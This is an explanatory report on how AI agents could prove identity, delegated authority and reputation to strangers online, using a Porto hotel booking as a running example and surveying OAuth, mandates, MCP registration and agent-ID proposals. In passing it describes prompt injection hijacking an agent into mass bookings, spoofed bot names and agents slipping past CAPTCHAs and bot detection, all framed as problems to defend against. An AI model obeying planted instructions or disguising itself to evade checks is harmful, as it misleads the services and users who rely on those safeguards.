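# Identity, credentials and reputation for AI agents on the open internet

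## What a stranger needs to know about an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Agents now browse websites, compare prices, negotiate and pay, often with people and companies that have never dealt with them before. Strangers usually decide whether to go ahead with a deal based on identity, credentials and reputation. These were developed for people and registered companies, which have a name that lasts for years, a memory of what they agreed to and an address where a court can send a letter, but an agent may have none of these.

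Automated visitors already make up a large part of web traffic. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for millions of websites, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots (Osmonbekov, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, 2026). The share depends heavily on which requests are counted. Cloudflare's data for July to September put it at 35.5% of web requests of every kind (TechnologyChecker, *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?*, 2026). Most of these bots are not agents in the sense used here. Many are crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or for training AI models.

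### A room for two nights

Suppose Ana wants a room in Porto for two nights. She tells her agent to spend at most €240 and to insist on free cancellation. The agent finds a twelve-room hotel whose owner also uses an agent to answer enquiries. The two agents exchange a few messages and settle on €220, and Ana's agent pays. Ana and the owner had not heard of each other before this, and their agents had never interacted.

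Before his agent gives up one of the twelve rooms, the owner might reasonably ask five questions about the counterparty, the other party to the deal.

- What software is this? A popular travel assistant and a script that someone wrote last night to tie up rooms can send the same polite message.
- Who stands behind it?
- What may it do? Ana may have allowed it to spend €220, or only to ask for prices.
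- How has it behaved before? Perhaps its earlier bookings ended with guests at the desk, perhaps with empty rooms.
- Who pays if things go wrong, for instance if Ana disputes the charge because the agent accepted a rate without free cancellation?

Ana's agent needs to know the same things about the hotel, since an agent that shows attractive photographs may not represent a real hotel. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a patient's claim. Unless each can check the other, an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit false claims, or the insurer's agent could reject genuine ones out of caution.

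South and colleagues want a third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted it the necessary permissions. That covers roughly the first three of the hotel's questions, but the questions about past conduct and payment for harm need something more. Yet Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, thinks settling liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. Her example, an agent that books a trip and exceeds the budget, is close to Ana's. She adds that services may need very different information depending on their problem, and sometimes need no identification. The hotel's owner may not care who Ana is if her agent pays in full and the payment cannot be reversed, but he will care a good deal if the agent asks him to hold the room until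 she arrives.

### What "identity" can name

The question "Who is this agent?" could have at least five answers. Suppose a travel start-up runs Ana's agent on a model it rents from an AI developer.

| What the name refers to | In the booking | What the hotel can settle by knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The AI model that the start-up rents | How capable the agent is likely to be, and which tricks are known to work on it |
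| The software | The start-up's travel assistant: the model with its instructions and tools | What the product is built to do |
| The instance | The one running copy that agreed to €220 | Which conversation the promise and the payment belong to |
| The operator | The start-up | Whom to contact if the software misbehaves |
| The principal | Ana, on whose behalf the agent acts | Who is coming to stay, and whose wishes the booking should match |

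Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) draw similar distinctions in *AI Identity* and argue that conflating the levels leads to mismatched solutions. The model's name is a weak clue, since Ana's assistant and a fraudster's can run on the same model. The software's name is a better clue, but the start-up may rewrite the assistant's instructions overnight. A web page the assistant reads may also contain prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. The hotel could then identify the product and the company correctly and still be dealing with an assistant that is doing the wrong thing.

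One configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, as Otsuka and colleagues note, and by default an agent may keep no memory from one session to the next. The copy that made the promise may be gone by the time Ana reaches Porto. Computing systems can issue a short-lived certificate to a running process to distinguish it from other copies, but the certificate doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

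An agent's operator, who runs it, is easy to confuse with its principal, for whom it works, because for older bots they were usually the same. Lee's *The age of agents* contrasts GPTBot, a crawler that fetches and indexes pages for OpenAI, with an agent that a user has told to book the best round-trip flight to New York. The crawler works for the company that runs it. The booking agent works for the user, even when it operates through another company's remote browser. In that case, the website receives a connection from that company's servers, with no sign of the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes losing sight of the user as the central problem with agent traffic.

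Standards engineers have not fully settled this either. Flanagan reports that participants at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, revisited the identifiers used in OAuth, a common standard for giving applications limited access to accounts. She writes that the standards community has not always been precise about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or one instance of it. The difference matters to the hotel because a complaint against one instance is useless once that instance stops running, while a complaint against the model would count against millions of people who had nothing to do with the booking.

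### Checking a claim

Every proposal uses the terms authentication and authorization. Authentication means checking that a party is who or what it says it is, and authorization means deciding what that party may do. A hotel clerk who compares a passport with a guest's face is authenticating the guest. The key card the clerk then hands over carries an authorization to open room 7 until noon on Sunday, and it has no name on it. The software equivalent of the card is a token, a short-lived credential that a program presents to a service to gain access. The list of actions a token permits is called its scope.

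Flanagan observes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. For example, the owner could be certain that he is dealing with the start-up's assistant and still not know whether Ana agreed to spend €220.

Most of the proposals rely on digital signatures. The start-up generates two long, mathematically linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, its software uses the message and the private key to calculate a string of characters, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the signer held the private key and nobody has altered the message since. If Ana's agent signs an offer of €220 and someone changes it to €20 on the way,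 the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so the hotel can check signatures without being able to forge them, whereas anyone who receives a password can use it.

A signature alone does not identify the key's owner. Under Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests, the operator publishes its public key at a fixed location on a web domain it controls, as Rijo explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). The hotel therefore learns that the request came from whoever controls that domain, but not whether they are honest, because a swindler can also register a domain and sign every message correctly.

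To learn more, the hotel needs a credential, which is a statement about a party, digitally signed so that others can check who issued it. The start-up might sign a statement that this agent acts for a customer with a working payment card. The owner can use the signature to verify that the start-up issued the statement, but he must decide whether to believe the start-up. Much of the argument over agent identity is about who should sign these statements.

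Reputation, a record of past conduct, helps others decide whether to deal with a party without relying on a trusted signer. It has two well-known weaknesses. One is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain influence or fake approval. For example, one person could use fifty accounts to post good reviews of a hotel that does not exist. The other is whitewashing, in which a party drops a name with a bad record and returns under a new one, as an agent might do after a string of unpaid bookings.

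### Why the older signals fail

Websites have long relied on rough clues to guess who is visiting, and the hotel's site has the same ones. The simplest is the user agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. Rijo points out that it is free text that any client can copy. A fraudster's script can therefore use the name of OpenAI's page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, and that fetcher could use Chrome's.

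Websites are more likely to refuse an AI agent that identifies itself honestly than one that claims to be an ordinary browser. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested the same pages from 4,705 popular websites under different names, keeping the software and network address fixed, and compared each response with what a visitor calling itself Chrome received. Sites refused "ChatGPT-User" 21% of the time, an invented research bot 5.7%, and "Firefox" 0.5%. Of the refusals under AI names, 61% disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome. But in a smaller sample, about a tenth of sites refused a program that was not a full browser, whatever name it gave.

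Sites seem to block agents more because their names are unproven than because they are agents. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's page fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The real fetcher used the same name but connected from an address that Anthropic publishes, and it received 77% of the pages. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and in most of the remaining cases the fetcher declined to proceed. The test covered only one company's fetcher reading pages, so the results may not carry over to Ana's booking, where an agent has to pay. They are still the best evidence available that proof of identity changes how websites treat an agent.

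That fetcher got through because of its network address. Checking addresses works tolerably well for a large company with its own published range, but smaller operators rent space from cloud providers. Rijo explains that cloud customers share addresses, which the providers reassign over time. A list of trusted addresses therefore soon goes out of date, and blocking one bad customer can block others who share its address. An agent that runs on Ana's laptop connects from her home address, so to a website it looks like Ana.

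Tests for humans fare worse. A CAPTCHA, such as a puzzle with distorted letters or traffic lights, exists to keep software out, so even a perfect one would turn away the agent of a guest who wants to pay. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that agents can use their models' reasoning to solve such puzzles. It also reports a test in which seven commercial and open-source browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a dummy website. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents. The paper's own classifier, which used typing, scrolling and mouse movement, told agents from people almost without error because the agents behaved so oddly. Some pasted whole passages at once, and one left just over a millisecond between keystrokes. The paper concedes that future agents may behave more like people. Even if the method keeps working, it would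 show the hotel only that Ana has sent software, which she may be willing to admit.

The password is the last of the old signals, and it does not distinguish an agent from its user. If Ana gives her agent the password to her account on a booking site, the site treats the agent as Ana. It cannot hold the agent to a lower spending limit than hers, and its records will show that she made the booking. South and colleagues imagine a more serious case, in which a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens every record, including a video that the agent cannot process, so the agent's recommendation does not take the video into account.

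Agents often run on borrowed or shared credentials. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys (secret strings that software uses as passwords) and the rest use credentials meant for people. These figures concern companies' own systems, where staff can ask colleagues whose agent it was, which the hotel in Porto cannot do.

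There are five competing views on what should replace these signals. The first is that an agent should carry proof of who sent it, and the second is that it should have an identifier and a record of its own. The third is that large intermediaries should vouch for the agents they have checked. The fourth is to replace such gatekeepers with open registries (public lists of agents), reputation records and deposits that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves. The fifth is that agents should be free to act without revealing who is behind them. Supporters of these views disagree largely about four questions: whether reputation can restrain an agent that can start again under a new name, whether an open system can stop one party from posing as many, whether a valid credential shows that the user wanted the action, and whether identifying an agent makes anyone accountable for what it does.

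## The view that an agent should carry proof of who sent it

Supporters of this view think an agent matters to a hotel mainly because it can make commitments for a person. The owner in Porto wants to know that Ana will come and pay. Supporters therefore want her agent to carry evidence, which he can check, that Ana sent it and of what she allowed it to do. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, call an agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it". They are executives of ChainIT, which designs systems for checking such authority. South and colleagues argued for the same approach a year earlier. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, also favour it.

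Supporters of this view also think most of the necessary technology already exists. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a running program that, like others, needs an identifier and credentials. The six authors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. They propose no new protocol because they think much recent work on agents reinvents mechanisms that engineers have used for years.

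South and colleagues most want to avoid a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. Ana could paste her card number into a chat and tell the assistant to spend at most €240, but the limit would then hold only if the assistant obeyed it, and the hotel could not see it. If she instead authorizes the assistant to spend up to €240 through a booking service that already holds her card, the service can refuse a charge of €241 whatever the assistant decides.

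### How the assistant gets permission

Suppose the hotel sells its rooms through a reservation site where Ana has an account. OAuth lets the assistant use that account without her password, much as a calendar service can read someone's itinerary from an airline. The site runs an authorization server, a program that issues tokens, and the hotel's booking system accepts those tokens. The exchange has five steps.

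1. The assistant generates a long random string, *v*, and keeps it secret. It calculates *c* = SHA-256(*v*), a hash, or short fingerprint, from which nobody can feasibly recover *v*. It then sends Ana's browser to the reservation site with *c*, its own identifier, the scope it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
2. Ana logs in, preferably with a passkey, which a fake login page cannot capture. The site shows her which program is asking and what it wants to do, and she approves.
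3. The site sends her browser back to the assistant's address with an authorization code that works once.
4. The assistant sends the code and *v* directly to the authorization server and proves its own identity with a key. The server hashes *v* and compares the result with *c* from step 1.
5. If the two match, the server issues an access token, which the assistant attaches to each request it makes to the booking system.

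The code in step 3 travels through Ana's browser, where a malicious app might intercept it. But the app could not exchange the code for a token, because it would not have *v*. Engineers call this check Proof Key for Code Exchange, and OAuth 2.1, the draft revision of the standard, requires it.

The token itself is usually a short signed text with a handful of fields.

| Field | In the booking | What the booking system learns |
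|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Ana's account | Whose booking this is |
| `client_id` | The travel assistant | Which software is asking |
| `aud` (audience) | The hotel's booking system | Whether the server issued the token for this system or another |
| `scope` | Search rooms, make a booking | Whether the request is on the list |
| `exp` (expiry) | 15:10 today | Whether the token is still good |

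A scope is often just a label such as "make a booking", so Ana can set a spending limit only if the reservation site has built in support for one. Otsuka and colleagues count this among OAuth's shortcomings for agents, since OAuth has no standard way to match scopes to what an agent is able to do.

Suppose Ana revokes the permission at 15:00. A booking system that checks the token's signature without contacting the authorization server may keep accepting the token until 15:10. A system that checks every token with the server detects the change immediately, but it cannot take bookings when the server is down. Kasselman and colleagues allow both designs. For either one, they recommend short token lifetimes and alerts through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets one system notify others that it has withdrawn a permission.

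An assistant may also keep working long after Ana has closed her browser, perhaps searching overnight for a better rate. If it then needs more than she approved, the authorization server can send a request to her phone and wait for an answer. Kasselman and colleagues want the authorization server to record a grant before the assistant goes ahead, so a "yes" typed into the assistant's own chat window isn't enough. They also bar the language model from seeing any credentials. The software around the model holds them, so planted text cannot make the model reveal them.

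### Acting for Ana or posing as her

Many agents skip these steps and impersonate the user, as an agent with Ana's password would. South (2025) argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services should be able to tell an agent from its user.

The token in the table makes that possible because it names both Ana and the assistant. This gets harder when a request passes through several systems. The reservation site may need to call the hotel's computer to hold the room, and that call needs a new token, which could easily name only Ana.

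OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard that the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, deals with this case. A program sends the authorization server a token for the person on whose behalf it is asking, and may add a token for whoever is acting. The server returns a new token. Under impersonation, the hotel's computer receives something like this:

```
{ "sub": "ana", "scope": "book" }
```

Under delegation, it receives this:

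```
{ "sub": "ana", "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }, "scope": "book" }
```

The `act` claim, short for "actor", records that the assistant is acting on Ana's authority. The hotel can apply a lower spending limit to the assistant than to Ana, and block the assistant without locking her out. If something goes wrong, the log has both names. The standard permits tokens with or without the `act` claim, so the claim helps only where the operators of authorization servers choose to include it.

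This scheme does not cover two common situations. The first is an agent acting for several people, since the `sub` field names only one. South knows of no popular protocol that would let a shared assistant plan the trip for Ana and two friends with different permissions for each. The second, more serious gap is agents that operate a website as a person would, by clicking and typing in a browser. Such an agent never asks for a token, so a small hotel whose website has only a booking form for people will get no `act` claim.

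### Three linked tokens

South and colleagues want the hotel to learn more than two names. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth through which a company such as Google can confirm to other websites who has logged in. Ana would log in to such a company, her OpenID provider, and register the assistant there. The start-up's software could handle the registration in the background. The hotel would then receive three tokens:

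- a user ID token, signed by the provider, which identifies Ana and is the same kind that websites already accept when someone logs in with a Google account;
- an agent-ID token, which describes the assistant and may hold anything from a bare identifier to a list of its abilities and known limits;
- a delegation token, signed by Ana, which sets out what the assistant may do and until when.

The delegation token also refers to the other two, for instance by including a hash of each. If a fraudster pairs Ana's delegation with the agent-ID token of his own script, the hash will not match and the hotel can refuse him. In the case of the physician's agent that could not process a video, the medical portal could have read in the agent-ID token that the agent handled only text, and asked a person to watch the recording.

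Ana will probably state her wishes in ordinary language, and software has to turn them into a scope. South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may touch, such as accounts, files and web addresses. They think plain-language limits are too ambiguous to enforce on their own and that hard limits should apply to resources, which are easier to list. In their design, a language model translates the user's sentence into formal rules, the user reviews the rules, and conventional software enforces them. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent read and write in one project's folders but not in the financial folders. The file system blocks access to the financial folders even if someone tricks the agent.

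Part of Ana's request fits this design well. Software can compare a price with €240 and keep the assistant away from her other bookings. "Free cancellation" is harder, because hotels attach different deadlines and fees to it, and someone has to decide which versions count. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translated rules, particularly when the rules are long, and leave testing such translation to later work.

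They raise other objections to their own proposal. Ana may have to sign in again for every new service, much as people do when they set up an email program. Her OpenID provider could see which services her agent visits and build a profile of her. The provider can limit what others learn by giving her a different identifier at each service, though this makes the system more complicated. They still prefer to start from OpenID Connect because websites and companies already use it and its software has been tested for years.

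### Passing on part of the authority

Ana's assistant might ask one agent to compare prices and another to complete the booking, and each needs some authority of its own. No agent can pass on more authority than it received, a rule that South's white paper calls scope attenuation.

| Grant | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her assistant | Find and book a room in Porto | €240 | Midnight |
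| Assistant to a price finder | Read room prices | €0 | 14:30 |
| Assistant to a booking helper | Book a room at one named hotel | €220 | 15:10 |

If a parent grant permits actions *A*, up to an amount *L*, until time *T*, every grant made from it must satisfy *A′* ⊆ *A*, *L′* ≤ *L* and *T′* ≤ *T*. The price finder therefore cannot book anything, even if text on a web page causes it to try.

The assistant can obtain the narrower tokens from the authorization server through token exchange. The server then knows about every grant and can cancel any of them, but each new helper means another request to the server and a short delay. Alternatively, the assistant can narrow a token by itself, using a format such as macaroons. Here the server starts with a secret key *K* and a condition, "Porto, up to €240", and calculates

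*t*₀ = H(*K*, "Porto, up to €240"),

where H is a hash function that takes a key as well as a text. The assistant receives *t*₀. To create the booking helper's token it adds a condition and calculates

*t*₁ = H(*t*₀, "this hotel only, up to €220").

It gives the helper *t*₁ and the text of both conditions but keeps *t*₀. The helper can add further conditions in the same way, but it cannot remove the €220 limit because it would need *t*₀, which nobody can compute from *t*₁. When the helper presents its token, the server repeats the calculation from *K* and checks that it gets the same value.

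Narrow tokens do not cap total spending, however. If the assistant gives two booking helpers €220 each, each token is within Ana's €240 limit, but together the helpers can spend €440, so somebody has to keep a running account. Blackburn and colleagues propose reserving money from the budget before authorizing a payment, so that two simultaneous requests cannot draw on the same €240.

Revocation is harder still. If Ana withdraws the assistant's authority, the server may have no record that the assistant has created further tokens, or for whom. South considers this problem largely unsolved. He suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, as well as how long the token lasts. A booking helper whose token works once can make at most one unwanted booking before the hotel learns that Ana has withdrawn authority.

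The hotel may also want to see the whole chain of delegation. Token exchange allows one `act` claim inside another, so a token can record that the helper acts for the assistant, which acts for Ana. But under RFC 8693, the hotel may consider only the current actor when deciding whether to grant access, and earlier actors are listed only for information. Otsuka and colleagues say OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but they find no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several steps. They regard this lack as the central gap in accountability for agents.

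Two organisations may describe permissions differently. South and colleagues imagine a project-management agent that asks another organisation's accounting agent for financial data and forwards its user's limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of those limits, which is read-only access to the amounts and vendors' names in one set of transactions. The user or the project-management agent approves this interpretation before any data is sent. This gives both sides a precise record, but the approval takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

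### Signed terms for a purchase

An access token limits what the assistant can do with Ana's account, but it doesn't record the terms on which she agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds that record with mandates, signed statements of what a user authorized an agent to buy and on what terms. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for agents' payments.

In the version South described in October 2025, a purchase involves two mandates. The Intent Mandate records Ana's instruction to book two nights in Porto for at most €240, with free cancellation. The Cart Mandate covers one particular purchase, such as a specific hotel on specific dates for €220. If Ana is at her computer, she looks at the offer and signs the Cart Mandate herself. If she is asleep, the assistant can generate it on her behalf, but only if the offer exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. It couldn't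 do so for a €210 room without free cancellation, or for any room at €250.

If Ana disputes the charge and claims that she never agreed to €220, the hotel's owner can show the bank her signed instruction and the signed purchase, and anyone can compare the two. An ordinary access token would not be enough, because it shows only that the assistant had permission to make bookings.

The comparison works best for prices and dates. If Ana asked for "somewhere quiet near the river", the assistant must judge whether a hotel qualifies, and two honest people might disagree. A mandate cannot show that Ana read what she signed or that the assistant understood her. It does record what she signed, so a dispute would be only about what her words meant.

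Mandates are used in addition to whatever protects the connection between the agent and the bank. For bank transfers and securities trades, South recommends FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth that the OpenID Foundation developed for high-risk services. FAPI ties each token to a key kept by the rightful holder, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without also stealing the key.

### When the two sides share no login provider

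All of this is easier when the agent and the service rely on the same authorization server, as when an employee's agent moves between the company's calendar and its customer database. In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South finds that existing standards handle this case well, but he describes the open web, where agents cross from one organisation to another, as largely unsolved. That is a substantial concession, because the hotel in Porto is on the open web.

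The example so far has relied on the reservation site, which dealt with both Ana and the hotel. If the hotel takes bookings directly, Ana has no account there. Kasselman and colleagues propose that her agent trade its token for a signed grant at the authorization server it already uses, then exchange the grant for a local token at the hotel's server. This spares Ana another registration, but the hotel's server has to trust the server that signed the grant. Companies that buy software from one another can arrange this in advance, but a twelve-room hotel is unlikely to have done so with every login provider its guests might use.

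Another option is a verifiable credential, a statement about Ana that a bank, employer or government office signs and gives to her. She or her agent can present it wherever she likes. The hotel can check the signature without contacting the issuer, so the issuer does not learn where Ana is staying. She can also disclose only part of a credential, for example that she is an adult but not her date of birth. South and colleagues see these as advantages over OpenID Connect, but developers would have to rebuild much of what it already provides, such as ways to renew and revoke credentials. South and colleagues expect practical systems to combine the two.

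The hotel must still decide which issuers to trust. For companies, it could rely on the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. The vLEI is a digitally signed version of that code. GLEIF authorizes issuers, each issuer checks a company and signs a credential for it, and the company can sign further credentials for people who hold particular roles. If Ana were travelling for work, her agent could present a chain of signatures from GLEIF to an issuer, to her employer, and then to her. The owner would need to trust only GLEIF to learn which company was sending a guest. The chain would not help with a private trip, because Ana would not be representing a company. KYA-OS, one of several "know your agent" projects named after banks' "know your customer" checks, also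 relies on signed credentials instead of a shared login provider.

South describes KYAPay, a protocol that puts verified identity details and payment information into a single signed token. This lets an agent register with a service it has never used and pay in the same exchange.

### Clients that nobody can trace

The main technical objection to this view comes from experience with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The hotel might use it to offer agents one tool for checking availability and another for booking. MCP had no authentication at first. Its developers then adopted OAuth, which expects each client (a program that asks for access) to have registered with the authorization server beforehand.

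Registration by hand does not work among strangers. The Model Context Protocol's developers noted that a server may not even exist when a client's makers release their software. They therefore allowed dynamic client registration, in which a program sends a server its name and return address and immediately receives an identifier. Ana's assistant could register with the hotel this way in less than a second.

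Anyone's program could register as a client. South calls this a critical security flaw, because it produced large numbers of clients with no link to any developer, company or other accountable party. A fraudster could register ten thousand clients to overwhelm a server, or give one client the name of a popular travel assistant. This also weakens the proof that Ana sent the agent. She has to log in and approve the request, but if the consent screen shows a familiar name that the fraudster chose, she may approve the wrong program.

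The response was to move the client's details to a web address that its operator controls, as *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) describes. The start-up publishes a page with the assistant's name, its return addresses and, if the assistant will prove its identity with a signature, its public key. The page's address is the assistant's identifier. When the assistant asks for access, the authorization server fetches the page and checks that the identifier on it exactly matches the address and that the page lists the return address given in the request. A copycat could use the same identifier, but it would not receive the authorization code, because the server would send the code to the start-up's address.

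MCP adopted the idea quickly. Its November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended metadata pages and made dynamic registration optional. The July 2026 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists dynamic registration as deprecated, meaning that new software should not adopt it and the developers plan to remove it. They have promised at least twelve months' notice before removing any feature, and for now dynamic registration remains available for servers that cannot yet read metadata pages.

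This answers part of the objection well. The hotel's server can now link each client to a web domain and accept or refuse it on that basis. Companies can also approve particular addresses in advance, according to slides from an IETF meeting in late 2025. But a domain is cheap, and a fraudster can publish a valid metadata page. Parecki and Smith also acknowledge that the method suits established web services better than programs without a stable public address, such as one still being developed on a laptop. An agent that Ana had written herself might therefore have more trouble getting in than a fraudster with a registered domain.

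### Where the standards stood in late 2026

Most documents that apply these methods to agents are still drafts. Kasselman and colleagues published the latest version of theirs in July 2026. By September, an IETF working group on the identity of running software had adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own. Adoption means that the group will keep developing the text, which the IETF has not yet approved. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the proposal in April and found that it left important security questions open. The July version largely refers readers to the security advice in the standards it combines.

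Parecki and Smith revised their draft on 2 November 2026. The IETF's OAuth working group backs it, and it is on course to become a formal standard. MCP has deprecated an established registration method in favour of the one in this draft, which can still change.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has moved more slowly. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and MCP, to their agents. Much of the NIST paper consists of questions to industry, such as how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how to connect an agent's identity with that of the person who approves its actions. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the paper contains no guidance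 on implementation.

Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside companies, where managers can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources at first, so the project does not yet cover the hotel's problem. Later stages could cover agents that serve individuals or deal with the public. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper. Galluzzo (2026) still described the demonstration project as planned in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on 10 November 2026.

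## The view that each agent should have its own identifier and record

Suppose Ana's assistant reads a web page with planted instructions and begins to hold rooms all over Porto. Every hotel it contacts receives valid proof that Ana sent it and allowed it to make bookings. The owner of the twelve-room hotel can block it from his own system once he notices, but he can't easily warn the other hotels, because the token he received works only with his system. Complaining about Ana would not help much, because she is asleep.

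Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and various co-authors argue that agents need their own identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) aims to let regulators learn where, why and by whom agents are used. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what an identifier might contain. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses identifiers alongside certificates and other shared systems that agents would need. Under these proposals, a counterparty or investigator could find out which running copy of an agent acted, what it can do, who has certified it and what trouble it has caused. The 2025 paper also calls for a way to link an agent to a legal person, but it treats that as a separate task, and the person's name would not necessarily be public.

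### What the identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* describes an ID as a container for a unique string, the identifier, and any useful information about the agent. The string could have two halves. All copies of the travel assistant would share one half, and the other would belong to a single copy. *Visibility into AI Agents* calls the accompanying information an agent card. Applied to Ana's booking, the suggestions in the three papers might look like this:

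| Part of the ID | In the booking | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `travel-assistant:7f31` | Anyone the agent deals with |
| System card | Test results and known weaknesses of the assistant | The hotel |
| Tools and permissions | It can browse and pay | The hotel |
| Certificates | An auditor's statement that it deletes guests' details after use | The hotel |
| Incidents | Two complaints about duplicate bookings | The hotel and regulators |
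| Related instances | The assistant that started this booking helper | The operator and investigators |
| User | Ana | Authorities with a legal reason to ask |

The operator would normally issue the ID, because it knows when a session begins and can attach the ID to whatever the agent sends. An agent that Ana runs on her own laptop has no such operator. For that case, Chan and his co-authors suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of security certificates to websites.

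*IDs for AI Systems* considers three ways to cheat. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the hotel, invent one and claim that the start-up issued it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two. The third is much harder to prevent, because something must tie the ID to the output of one running agent. Even then, the hotel depends on the start-up to keep the information accurate. The paper cites OpenAI, which by April 2024 had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published at launch.

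### Stopping one instance

With IDs, the hotels in Porto could each block instance `7f31` and report it to the operator named in its ID. The start-up would receive a dozen complaints about the same instance within an hour, look at what it was doing, stop it and tell Ana. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes how a regulator could use IDs against fraud by finding an identifier in a suspicious payment, looking up the agent card and asking the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

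This is the main reason to attach the ID to an instance. Only Ana's copy has read the planted text, and a hotel that blocked the whole model would also turn away other customers' bookings. Chan and his co-authors define an instance roughly as one user's chat session. They still want the ID to include information about the model, because a weakness in the model affects every copy.

Their scheme relies on cooperation that a criminal can withhold. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates several sub-agents to make them. If each sub-agent's ID links to the original agent, the police can follow the links back to the user. But a scammer could choose an operator that issues no IDs, or run the agents himself. The telephone company could then refuse to connect agents without IDs. Even if this worked, the paper concedes that the police could probably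 have traced the calls through internet addresses, so the IDs might only have saved time.

If IDs are easy to steal, honest users can also suffer, because other people's misconduct would be recorded under their names. Chan and his co-authors therefore recommend limited experiments. A service might limit agents without an ID to fewer requests per minute, and require IDs only for actions such as large payments. This level of caution seems right because, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges, the system's usefulness depends on other parties recognising the IDs.

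### Who checks the checker

A certificate in an agent's ID is only as reliable as the checking behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. Websites with its seal were less trustworthy on average than those without it, probably because the seal appealed most to sites that needed help appearing trustworthy.

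Certificates for agents have the added problem that agents change. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, would certify a deployment, meaning a particular model version with its instructions, tools, credentials, computing environment and responsible owner at a given time. They write the scope of the certificate for a deployment *D* as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*),

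where *T* is how independently the agent acts, *O* is the setting it works in, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and *C* is the set of controls that contain it. For Ana's assistant, *O* might be hotel bookings in Portugal and *C* the reservation site's €240 limit. The certificate ceases to apply if the agent leaves any part of this scope, and a new model or tool can void it.

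The draft has three levels of evidence. The institution can assert that its agent meets the claim, test the agent in its own environment, or have a qualified outsider run the same tests. A hotel would want the third level from a start-up it had never heard of. But Hsu and colleagues designed the scheme for banks, and a small travel company may not be able to afford a new assessment every time it changes its software.

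### Registration by law

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments should require the registration of advanced models and of agents, under separate regimes. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), she compares this to the registration of companies, cars and pesticides, which lets the state know what exists before deciding how to regulate it.

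Her proposal for models is the more detailed one in that paper. A developer would tell a national registry how much computing power and data it used in training, how many parameters the model has, where the data came from, what tests it ran and what risks it knows of. Registration would not require passing any test, and the government would keep the disclosures confidential. Companies that buy access to a model would face penalties for failing to check its registration, much as employers do for failing to check that someone may work in the country. The government could quickly stop the use of a model by suspending its registration. This would suit a dangerous capability that every copy shares, but it would be far too broad a way to stop Ana's assistant, because it would also stop every other assistant that runs on the same model.

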